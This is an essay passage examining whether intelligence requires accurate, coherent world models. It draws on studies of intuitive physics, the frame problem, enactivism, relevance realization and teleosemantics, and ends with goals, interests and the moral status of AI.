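Psychologists have stronger evidence that human models are faulty than the example of one five-year-old. In *Curvilinear Motion in the Absence of External Forces* (1980), Michael McCloskey, Alfonso Caramazza and Bert Green showed college students drawings of curved tubes seen from above. They asked the students to draw the path a ball would take after shooting out of each tube. The ball would go straight, because nothing pushes it sideways once it leaves the tube, but many students drew a path that kept curving. Over half the students, including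 many who had taken physics courses, showed serious misconceptions about motion across this and similar problems.

McCloskey thought the students had a theory, much like one from the Middle Ages, that the tube gives the ball a tendency to curve that gradually fades. If so, their model was wrong but coherent. A later experiment suggests it may not have been coherent. In *Intuitive Reasoning about Abstract and Familiar Physics Problems* (1986), Mary Kaiser, John Jonides and Joanne Alexander asked people about water coming out of a curved hose as well as a ball coming out of a curved tube. People did better with the hose, but this didn't help them with the ball, and some made opposite predictions about two situations that are physically the same.

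People also overestimate how much they know about causes. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil first asked 16 Yale graduate students to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood devices such as a zip, a flush toilet and a cylinder lock. The students then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell, and further experiments with other groups gave the same result.

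The fall was smaller or absent when people rated their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or procedures such as baking biscuits, so general overconfidence doesn't explain it. Rozenblit and Keil suggest that people confuse what they know with what they could work out by looking at the device. Someone who can see the parts of a lock may follow how it works without being able to explain it from memory. Similarly, people in the maze experiments could keep their construals small because the obstacles they ignored were still in view.

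### What the reply proves

If we accept that students at Yale are intelligent, these experiments show that intelligence doesn't require a complete model. They also count against requiring perfect accuracy or coherence. But they don't show that every gap is harmless. Not knowing how a zip works rarely matters to someone who only has to pull it. A driver who expects a car to keep following a bend after its tyres lose their grip has made much the same mistake as the students with the ball, and may run off the road.

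Marcus describes a case in which a gap cost money. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic gave its model Claude a small shop to run, and the shop lost money. When an employee questioned a 25 percent discount for Anthropic staff, who were about 99 percent of the customers, Claude agreed and announced that it would end discount codes. Within days it was offering them again. A forgetful shopkeeper might do the same, but the owner would still lose money.

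The reply also doesn't show that human and machine gaps are of the same kind. In *LLMs are not like you and me* (2025), Marcus accepts that brains and neural networks have some things in common, such as layers of feature detectors. But he compares them to a car and a rocket, which both have a passenger compartment and move in very different ways. This is a fair warning, though an analogy can't show how different brains and neural networks are.

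One possible difference is in the response to a contradiction. *Illusions of Understanding from Outsourcing Thinking to LLMs* says that noticing a contradiction makes people stop and reconsider, though it accepts that they often miss contradictions in complicated problems. Noticing one also doesn't guarantee a lasting correction. Many of McCloskey's students had learned in a physics class that objects move in straight lines unless a force acts on them, yet they still drew the curve. This looks a little like ChatGPT's behaviour with the queen, where it could state a rule without applying it.

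A useful comparison would therefore look at more than the number of errors, because equal scores on Marcus's original list of questions can't settle whether people and language models differ in kind. Researchers could give both the same contradictory beliefs to correct, and check whether the correction lasts and spreads to related questions. If people did much better, Marcus would have evidence for a difference in kind, or at least a large difference in degree.

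### A bag of map pieces

John Wentworth tried to describe the difference in *Insofar as I think LLMs don't really understand things* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong. He asks the reader to imagine photographing many small parts of a world map and putting the pictures in a bag. A human-like mind would assemble them into one map, while a mind like a language model's would leave them in the bag. The second mind could link three or four pictures to answer a question, but it would never see the whole map and wonder whether the continents had once fitted together. It also wouldn't notice if the pictures couldn't be assembled into one map.

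Wentworth says he holds this view when he is feeling sceptical, and he trusts his feeling that something is missing more than any explanation of what it is. The image also combines two faults. If all the pictures come from one accurate map, they agree with each other, but the mind's model omits the relations between them. If the pictures can't form a map at all, the model is incoherent.

As a mathematical example of incoherence, Wentworth notes that language models often define a symbol in one part of a proof and later use it to mean something else. A commenter had received a page-long proof about "countable sequences" that switched without notice, halfway through, between sequences of countable length and sequences with countable values. Wentworth compares such proofs to a crystal that starts growing in two places, so that the two parts don't line up when they meet. He thinks someone who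 pictured the whole proof before writing it would be less likely to make this mistake.

Several commenters objected that people don't assemble a single map either. One had assumed in a strategy game that a unit of food was worth about as much as a unit of industry, and that a 10 percent increase in food was worth about as much as a 10 percent increase in industry. But 10 percent more industry meant about 5 extra units, and 10 percent more food meant about half a unit, so the second assumption made a unit of food worth about ten units of industry. The commenter played for dozens of hours before noticing the contradiction.

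Wentworth accepts that larger models put together larger consistent pieces, but he tentatively suggests that people can notice and fix inconsistencies as they go, without needing a brain three times the size. A parent replied that no amount of explaining had taught a three-year-old the difference between a city and a country, though their five-year-old understood it easily. Children may be unable to achieve some kinds of coherence until their brains develop further.

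No finite mind could check all its beliefs for consistency. A set of 100 statements has 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations of true and false, more than 10³⁰, and in the hardest cases every known method requires an impossibly long search. A sensible standard would require consistency only among beliefs that the agent has to use together, such as the steps of one proof. Language models fail even this weaker standard when they switch the meaning of a symbol, but so do people. Another commenter said that students and professional mathematicians often prove something about objects with four properties and later apply it to an object with only three.

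One commenter suggested a test: cut two maps into squares, mix them up, and ask a language model to sort them back into two coherent maps. The commenter expected models to fail, but mainly because they were bad at interpreting images. A text version would mix up the sentences of two proofs that use the same symbols. A model's score would show whether it can assemble the pieces when asked, but not whether it does so unprompted, as Wentworth thinks people do.

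### Can an incoherent system have beliefs?

The philosopher David Lewis once held inconsistent beliefs about the layout of Princeton. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), he recalled believing that Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Lewis thought that his beliefs had been divided into separate fragments, which guided him on different occasions, so that he never acted on all three at once. His mental map was incoherent in the same way as the Underground map with a misplaced station, yet he clearly had beliefs about Princeton and could find his way around.

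If fragmented beliefs are still beliefs, contradictions alone can't show that a language model has none. Murray Shanahan's *Talking about Large Language Models* (2022) argues that a bare language model lacks beliefs for a different reason: it can't check its output against the world and update in response. This resembles Marcus's demand that a model be updatable. Shanahan's argument applies less clearly to a language model that can search the web or run a program and respond to the result.

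Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), look for beliefs inside the network. They propose four conditions for a pattern of activations to count as something like a belief:

- Accuracy: it tends to track what is true, at least in areas where we should expect the model to know.
- Coherence: it treats logically related statements consistently.
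- Uniformity: it represents truth in the same way across different subjects.
- Use: the network relies on it to produce its output.

Most of the chess networks that Balogh and Jelasity studied seem to fail the last condition, because the board represented in their last layer had little effect on the next move. That representation might have been accurate without being anything like a belief. Accuracy and coherence also come in degrees, so a language model could have something like beliefs about one subject and only a loose collection of associations about another.

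### All or nothing, or more and less

If intelligence is all-or-nothing, a critic who argues that an imperfect model rules it out needs to specify how good a model has to be. A high standard excludes many of the college students in McCloskey's experiments, while one low enough to include the five-year-old might also include some language models.

A critic could instead require a certain kind of model, however good or bad it is. Marcus does something like this when he complains that nobody can point to the place in a language model that holds all its information about a particular person, as one could in a database. But neuroscientists can't point to such a place in a brain either, and we don't conclude that people lack intelligence.

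Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as a matter of degree. On that view, a faulty model can make a system less intelligent than it would be with a better one. Alexander could accept this conclusion, which is much weaker than saying the system isn't intelligent at all. A single blunder then counts for little, because a system's intelligence depends on how often it fails and in how wide a range of situations. In *From Tokens to States*, Dubois (2026) takes a similar approach to world models, treating language models as a special case of them and arguing for a continuous path from one to the other.

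LeCun says that human intelligence is specialised for what helped our species survive and isn't general at all, which is why a $30 gadget can beat most of us at chess. He also cites the "no free lunch" theorems of machine learning, which he takes to mean that any system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently. If he is right that intelligence divides into domains, a poor model of physics makes a system less intelligent about the physical world but doesn't reduce its skill with language.

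This fits awkwardly with LeCun's remark at Brown that AI systems "fool us into thinking they are smart because they manipulate language". If human intelligence is a collection of specialised abilities, skill with language is surely one of them. He may only mean that people wrongly infer other abilities from that skill. That warning is reasonable, because people who speak fluently usually have a good deal of practical knowledge too, and machines may not.

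The demand for reliability holds up best under these distinctions, because coping with unfamiliar environments is part of what Legg and Hutter mean by intelligence. But reliability is judged by what a system does, so a critic who demands it can't also say that the system would lack intelligence no matter how well it performed. Faults in the model matter because they may explain or predict failures, but they do so imperfectly. For example, the taxi network that produced an impossible map of Manhattan also coped best with detours.

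How much causal structure a model needs also depends on the domain. A system that can't predict the results of its actions will have trouble planning anything, so LeCun has good reason to care about causal structure. But people plan successfully with a shallow knowledge of causes. Most people know that turning a key opens a lock but couldn't explain how. Recent AI systems have also worked out how to complete many of the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, which suggests that some of them can learn what their actions do, at least in simple artificial worlds. Success in these games isn't evidence that they can do the same in the physical world, which is LeCun's main concern.

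### Dominoes, a proof and an atom

Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi argue in *Beyond World Models* that even a very good world model might not be enough for understanding. They define a world model as a representation that tracks objects, their states and the rules by which those states change. They are responding to people such as the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who thinks language models understand the world to some extent and took the Othello experiments as compelling evidence that they build world models.

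Their first case comes from Douglas Hofstadter, who imagined a computer made of dominoes that spring back up after they fall. To test whether 641 is prime, someone lines up 641 dominoes at the start and knocks over the first one. The falling dominoes set off tests for possible divisors. If any test finds a divisor, a particular row of dominoes falls, and if none does, a different row falls.

Suppose someone asks why the dominoes in the first of these rows never fall. Using a model that tracks every domino, one can answer only that their neighbours never fell, that the neighbours' neighbours never fell, and so on. A better answer is that 641 is prime. Gupta and Pruthi argue that no amount of tracking dominoes would reveal this.

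The second case is a proof. Gupta and Pruthi quote the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who thought that most people want to know why the steps of a proof come in a particular order, as well as whether each one is correct. Their example is Don Zagier's one-sentence proof that every prime number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares. For the prime 13, it goes like this:

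1. List every triple of positive whole numbers (x, y, z) for which x² + 4yz = 13. There are three: (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1).
2. A complicated rule pairs the second triple with the third and leaves the first by itself, so the number of triples is odd.
3. Now pair the triples in a simpler way, by swapping y and z. Since the number is odd, at least one triple must be left without a partner, and its y and z must be equal.
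4. That triple is (3, 1, 1), so 13 = 3² + 4 × 1 × 1 = 3² + 2².

Gupta and Pruthi say that many mathematicians can easily verify Zagier's proof but struggle to understand it. A reader can check every step without seeing why anyone would think of the complicated rule it uses. A model that represents the proof as a series of valid steps can't pick out the crucial idea, counting the same set in two ways.

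Their third case is Niels Bohr's model of the atom, in which electrons can occupy only certain orbits and give off light when they jump to a lower one. Someone can easily picture this and still wonder why Bohr proposed something so odd. He wanted to explain why atoms emit light only at certain sharp frequencies, which correspond to the differences in energy between the orbits. Gupta and Pruthi, following the philosopher Karl Popper, argue that someone who doesn't know about this problem doesn't understand the theory as a solution to it.

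An obvious objection is that a world model can include abstract facts, such as that 641 is prime. Gupta and Pruthi reply that if a model's states can include anything, no failure of understanding could count against the theory that understanding consists in having a world model. This criticism is fair when someone adds the missing fact after each failure, but less convincing when researchers say in advance which abstract states they expect to find. Representing primality also helps with prediction, which is what world models are for, because someone who knows that 641 is prime can tell which row of dominoes will fall without following the dominoes one by one.

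The examples of the proof and the atom are harder to answer this way, because knowing why Bohr proposed his theory doesn't change what it predicts about an atom. They suggest that people use "understanding" for several achievements, and that accurate prediction is only one of them. This counts against the claim that a good model of the world is enough for every kind of understanding.

Gupta and Pruthi's view doesn't support the argument from imperfect models. They allow for understanding without world models, so on their view the absence of a good model wouldn't prove a lack of understanding. The kind of understanding they describe also can't be required for intelligence, because a mathematician who can verify Zagier's proof without seeing the point of it is still intelligent.

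## Must the world matter to the agent itself?

A mathematician can care whether a proof is correct even if she misses its point. Some philosophers and biologists think machines lack this kind of concern, and that this matters more than any gap or contradiction in the machines' models. They argue that nothing is good or bad for a machine, so nothing can be relevant to it, and that a machine that leaves something out is only applying its designers' idea of what matters. On this view, selective modelling counts as intelligence only if the agent has something at stake.

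The argument starts from how hard it is to choose what to leave out of a model. Comparing every simplified model of a maze takes more work than it saves, and the world outside a maze has far more to ignore.

### Three robots and a bomb

The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated the difficulty with three imaginary robots in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984). The first, R1, has to look after itself. It learns that its spare battery is on a wagon in a locked room with a time bomb, so it pulls the wagon out of the room. The bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knows this, but hasn't worked out that pulling the wagon will also move the bomb.

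The designers then build R1D1, which works out the side effects of its plans. It deduces that pulling the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and the bomb goes off while it is trying to prove something about how many times the wheels will turn. So they build R2D1, which can label consequences as relevant or irrelevant. It sits outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant consequences to a list of things to ignore, until the bomb goes off.

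R2D1 has to consider a consequence before it can label it irrelevant. If pulling the wagon has 100,000 consequences and each takes a thousandth of a second to check, R2D1 needs 100 seconds, which is too long if the bomb explodes in a minute. Dennett quotes the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, who pointed out that extra rules about relevance don't help a system that reasons by logic. Each new rule only lets it prove more, so it still produces all the useless conclusions, along with statements that they are irrelevant.

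More accurate knowledge wouldn't help either. Dennett imagines that R1D1 knows the exact probability of every effect of its actions, including a 0.997 probability that the bomb will stay on the moving wagon. The robot would still have to find this fact among all the others in time to use it.

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes had introduced the name "frame problem" for a narrower difficulty. A robot that reasons by logic needs rules about what each action leaves unchanged. It might need one rule saying that a blue object stays blue when the robot moves it, another for when the robot picks it up, and another for when the robot gives it away. With 20 kinds of action and 100 properties, it could need 2,000 rules. A general rule that blue things stay blue would be wrong whenever somebody painted one another color. The designers could tell the robot to assume that an action changes only what its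 description mentions, but then a robot carrying a plate of turkey to the table would expect the turkey to stay in the kitchen.

Philosophers have mostly been interested in the broader problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* quotes Jerry Fodor's version, the question of how a robot's program determines which beliefs to reconsider after the robot acts. In *Cognition in Context*, Wheeler (2008) describes the broader problem as the difficulty of explaining, without magic, how anything can respond to what is relevant in its present context.

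Language models have had trouble with the frame problem too. *ProRAC* (2025) reports errors about what an action leaves unchanged, its indirect effects, and what must be true for it to work. However, the models tested, such as DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini, are now old.

Dennett thought the frame problem applied to people as well as machines, since nobody knows how people make a midnight snack without first considering whether mayonnaise dissolves knives. He suspected that people plan rather badly and make up for it by remembering other people's mistakes and checking their progress often. This resembles the just-in-time model of how people solve mazes. A robot that imagined the scene step by step might see the bomb move with the wagon without having to prove anything, but it would still have to recognise that this mattered and that the squeaking wheels didn't.

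### What matters to a living thing

Enactivists look for the source of relevance in biology. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Enactivism* traces their view to a 1991 book, *The Embodied Mind*, in which Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch described cognition as an activity by which an organism brings forth a world that matters to it.

A living cell makes its own parts, including the membrane that holds them together. Varela and Humberto Maturana called this self-production autopoiesis. If it stops, the cell dies, so some conditions are good for the cell and others are bad. Thompson (2012) gives the example of bacteria that swim towards higher concentrations of sucrose, which is food for them. Enactivists call this activity sense-making, and *Making sense of sense making* (2012) describes it as the basis of all cognition.

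But self-production alone can't explain why more sucrose is better than less. A thriving cell and a cell that will starve in an hour are both still producing themselves. The philosopher Ezequiel Di Paolo therefore added a second requirement, adaptivity: the organism must register whether its conditions are getting better or worse and adjust to them. Thompson agrees that living things need adaptivity. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) acknowledge that such additions extend the original theory of autopoiesis and may depart from it. *A Matter of Time* (2026) similarly holds that an organism is an agent only if what it measures and controls helps it maintain and revise the conditions of its own existence.

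Enactivism gives a simple account of Uexküll's Umwelt, in which the tick's few cues are relevant because they help her get blood before she dies. The account also seems to explain what is wrong with R2D1, which has no concerns of its own to make the bomb stand out from the turning of the wheels.

However, Dennett's story poses a problem for this diagnosis. R1's only task is to fend for itself, and the battery is its energy supply, so it has as much at stake as a designer could give it. An enactivist can reply that R1 doesn't produce itself and that its designers gave it the task. But even if R1 were alive, it would still have to work out that pulling the wagon would move the bomb. Having a stake determines which consequences are relevant, but the agent also needs a way to find them in time. A chess player similarly has to find the relevant consequences of a move in time, even when only a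 knight is in danger.

It is also unclear whether being able to die is enough to make anything matter to an organism. Varela and Andreas Weber interpreted an organism's self-maintenance as a kind of self-affirmation. In an extended abstract for the AISB50 convention, Barrett questions whether the precariousness of life supports this interpretation. A cell must avoid certain conditions to continue existing, but it takes a further argument to show that the cell values continuing.

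### Can an algorithm find what is relevant?

In *Relevance Realization and the Emerging Framework in Cognitive Science*, Vervaeke, Lillicrap and Richards (2012) called the process of finding what is relevant "relevance realization". They argued that it was becoming the criterion for what counts as cognitive. They didn't look for a feature that all relevant things share, because no fact is relevant in every situation, just as no trait makes an animal fit in every environment.

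Their explanation is that processes with opposite effects keep each other in check. In his lectures, *Awakening from the Meaning Crisis*, John Vervaeke compares this to how one part of the nervous system raises arousal while another lowers it. The most important balance is between efficiency and resilience. An efficient animal keeps returning to the best feeding place it knows, while a resilient one also checks other places in case the food runs out. By continually adjusting this balance, an animal can respond to what matters now without a general rule for relevance.

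A programmer could write an algorithm that does this. But Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, who include Vervaeke, argue that no algorithm can completely capture relevance realization. They think the earlier account took goals for granted. Their argument has roughly five premises:

1. Organisms live in a "large world", where nobody can list in advance everything that might become relevant.
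2. An algorithm works in a "small world", where someone has already fixed the symbols, the rules and the problem.
3. An algorithm can't choose its own small world, because that choice is another problem that someone would have to define first, and so on without end.
4. Relevance depends on goals, and only something that produces itself and can perish has goals of its own.
5. Algorithms can't completely capture systems whose parts all produce one another, as those of organisms do.

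Jaeger and colleagues conclude that agency and cognition are not fundamentally computation, though they accept that computers can imitate parts of relevance realization. They compare their argument to Kurt Gödel's proof that any sufficiently powerful system of mathematics leaves some truths unprovable.

Even if nobody can list everything that might be relevant, an agent may not need such a list. The tick uses a handful of cues and ignores everything else. Jaeger and colleagues say that organisms choose well enough, not perfectly. If so, organisms also miss things that matter, and failing to capture relevance completely isn't a weakness specific to algorithms. Jaeger and colleagues would have to show that algorithms can't find relevant things well enough.

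One could also deny that choosing an algorithm's symbols and rules determines what it treats as relevant. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) points out that a language model starts training with small, similar weights, as if all the tokens in a text were about equally relevant to the next one, and that training then makes some combinations of tokens matter much more than others. The programmers chose the tokens and the training goal, but they didn't specify these distinctions. Jaeger and colleagues would reply that the programmers still supplied the frame indirectly, which is true, but a bacterium didn't choose its receptors either.

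*Realize What Matters* (Theologitis, Light and colleagues, 2026) turns relevance realization into a program that answers questions about large collections of documents. A language model summarises what each document contributes to the question, then rereads the documents and summarises them again in light of the other summaries. The program uses the new summaries to choose a structure for the information, such as a table or a graph, and searches that structure for the answer.

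One test question asked who died because of Dracula in Bram Stoker's novel, which consists of letters, diaries and newspaper reports. A newspaper describes an unidentified corpse tied to a ship's helm. The report seems unrelated until it is reread with the captain's log in mind, where he says that he plans to tie his hands to the wheel. The program identified all 13 victims, while nine other systems failed. On two collections of test questions, it beat the best of those systems by about 20 and 8 percentage points.

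These results are evidence against the claim that algorithms never face a problem of relevance, because the program changed what it treated as relevant when it learned more. They don't show that a program can set its own goals, because people supplied the question, the documents and the number of rounds of reading.

The endless series of choices in the third premise can also stop if an agent inherits one of them. Jaeger and colleagues say that bacteria can tell good from bad because of trial and error over countless generations. No single bacterium had to work out which problem to solve. Training might do the same for a machine. Jaeger and colleagues could answer that evolution keeps creating goals and possibilities that nobody could have listed beforehand, whereas training pursues a fixed target. A fixed target may limit how far a machine can go beyond its original task, but it doesn't show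 that the machine can't find what is relevant to that task.

The fifth premise comes from the biologist Robert Rosen. Jaeger and colleagues say he derived it rigorously, but also call it a conjecture and add "if true" when drawing a conclusion from it. Even if no algorithm captures everything about an organism, an algorithm might still capture how the organism finds food. *Closing the Loop* (2024) agrees that algorithms can't fully capture relevance realization, but objects that Jaeger and colleagues equate computation with Turing machines and conventional computer designs. If other physical processes also count as computation, cognition could be computation without being an algorithm.

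### Goals from somewhere else

The remaining premise, that a machine has no goals of its own, is usually true in one sense, since people choose what a machine is for. But a goal can guide behaviour wherever it came from. A courier delivers a parcel for someone else's reasons, and still has to decide which streets and traffic reports matter. MuZero's designers gave it the goal of scoring well, and that goal influenced what its model represented. People didn't choose all their goals either. Hunger evolved, and many other goals came from parents and employers.

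In the 1980s, the philosopher Ruth Millikan argued that a history of selection can give something a purpose. In her account, a trait's function is whatever earlier versions of the trait did that explains why it still exists. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped animals survive, so pumping is the heart's function. A heart that can't pump still has this function, which is why we call it defective.

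Millikan uses the same idea to explain what a signal is about. The frog's convexity fibres fire when a small dark object moves past, and the frog snaps at it. Snapping helped the frog's ancestors when the object was food. On Millikan's account, the signal therefore means roughly that there is food there, and it is false when the object is something an experimenter is moving with a magnet. A signal can be false most of the time, provided it was right often enough for the response to be worthwhile.

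This also suggests an answer to Cohen's objection that a jewel beetle's percept might represent only a shiny brown surface. Approaching such surfaces helped male beetles reproduce when the surfaces belonged to females, so the percept means that a female is there, and a male on a bottle is mistaken. But selection may not settle what a signal means. Karen Neander, another philosopher who explains content by biological function, thinks the frog's signal is about something small, dark and moving rather than food. Frogs that responded to such objects also caught food, so both interpretations fit the history of selection.

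Training resembles this kind of history in one important way. OthelloGPT's training adjusted its weights in directions that improved its predictions of legal moves. The activations that encode the board probably exist because they helped with those predictions, much as hearts exist because they pumped blood. If the activations encode a piece on an empty square, the next prediction may go wrong, so it makes sense to call them mistaken. By contrast, the orbit network trained by Vafa and colleagues seems to have predicted positions without relying on the true forces, so this account gives no reason to think it had states whose function was to represent those forces.

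Evolution works on populations that reproduce, while training usually changes one network in small, calculated steps. This difference is probably not decisive, because Millikan also allows that an individual's trial-and-error learning can create functions. It matters more that evolution keeps traits that helped organisms survive and reproduce, whereas training favours changes that improve a score chosen by people. A network's states could therefore have functions, and even be about something, without anything being good or bad for the network.

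History also seems to matter more for meaning than for ability. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact copy of him. On Millikan's account, the copy's heart has no function at first and its thoughts have no content, because nothing selected them. Yet the copy could find its way to Davidson's house as well as he could. By Legg and Hutter's definition, the copy is therefore as intelligent as Davidson.

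### Does a model need a community?

In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) thinks machines lack a place in human society. He follows Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that words get their meaning from their use in shared activities, and Robert Brandom, who describes an assertion as a commitment that other people can challenge. If a language model recommends the wrong dose of a drug and a nurse gives it to a patient, people can hold the nurse and the hospital responsible. The model made no commitment, so Fenoglio thinks it is outside the practice that gives its words meaning.

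Fenoglio applies this to world models too. He calls a world model "a representation without a practice" and argues that making it more detailed brings it no closer to meaning anything. He considers the objection that JEPA, LeCun's design for predicting abstract summaries, keeps only what is relevant to a task, much as human meaning depends on the situation. He replies that JEPA's designers decide what is relevant when they specify its objectives and how it should divide up tasks. In a human practice, people can argue about what matters, change their minds and answer for the result.

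Jaeger and colleagues' example of bacteria is a good reply. Sugar is relevant to a bacterium even though no other bacterium holds it to account. Tolman and Honzik's rats used what they had learned about a maze without having to justify it to anyone. If meaning requires a practice of giving reasons, a rat's map has no meaning, but the rat can still use it to find food. Fenoglio could limit his claim to the kind of meaning that assertions have, which would suit his main subject, conversations between people and language models. But then he wouldn't have shown that a machine's world model can't represent its surroundings the way a rat's does.

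This reply suggests that relevance doesn't depend on social practice. It doesn't prove that machines have meaningful models, because a bacterium has its own survival at stake and a language model doesn't. Fenoglio also says that no behaviour could show a system has the standing he requires, because standing is a position among other people, not an ability. His argument therefore can't show that a machine lacks intelligence in Legg and Hutter's sense. He leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system this position.

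### Goals, interests and feelings

Saying that something matters to an agent can mean three different things:

- The agent has a goal if its behaviour tends to bring about some result and adjusts when something gets in the way.
- It has an interest if things can go well or badly for it.
- It has feelings if there is something it is like to be that agent, for example when it is in pain.

Goals, interests and feelings don't always go together. A chess program has the goal of winning, but it would be odd to say that losing harms it. An oak tree has an interest in getting water, though there is little reason to think it feels thirst. Someone under a general anaesthetic has an interest in the surgeon not making a mistake, but isn't pursuing a goal or feeling anything. A smoker's goal of having another cigarette conflicts with their interest in staying healthy.

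The argument by Jaeger and colleagues assumes that having a goal requires having an interest. If a goal is only a result that an agent steers towards, the claim that machines have no goals is false, because Brooks's robot Herbert had the goal of collecting cans. If a goal also requires an interest, the claim is more plausible, but someone who thinks a machine can find what is relevant without having interests has no reason to accept that relevance requires goals of this kind.

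Even on their account, having an interest doesn't imply having feelings. They say a bacterium isn't aware of what it is doing, although they also believe relevance realization is at the root of consciousness. The internal variables that Nayebi compares to emotions wouldn't have to involve feeling either.

*Why Is Anything Conscious?* (2024) argues for a closer connection between relevance and consciousness. It gives a mathematical version of relevance realization and claims that, with enough scale and the right incentives, a system that learns to generalise as well as possible will develop several levels of self. If these selves are conscious, learning to pick out what matters could produce consciousness under those conditions. But a proof that a system will represent itself doesn't by itself show that the system feels anything. Showing that also requires a philosophical argument, which many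 people would reject.

An agent's selective modelling doesn't settle its moral status either, meaning whether we owe it consideration for its own sake. If moral status depends on the ability to suffer, as Peter Singer argues, we need to know whether the agent has feelings. If it depends on having interests, a bacterium may have a better claim to moral status than MuZero, although MuZero can do far more. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that some AI agents may have wellbeing because they have beliefs and desires, whether or not they are conscious. Even on their view, a selective model isn't enough without desires.
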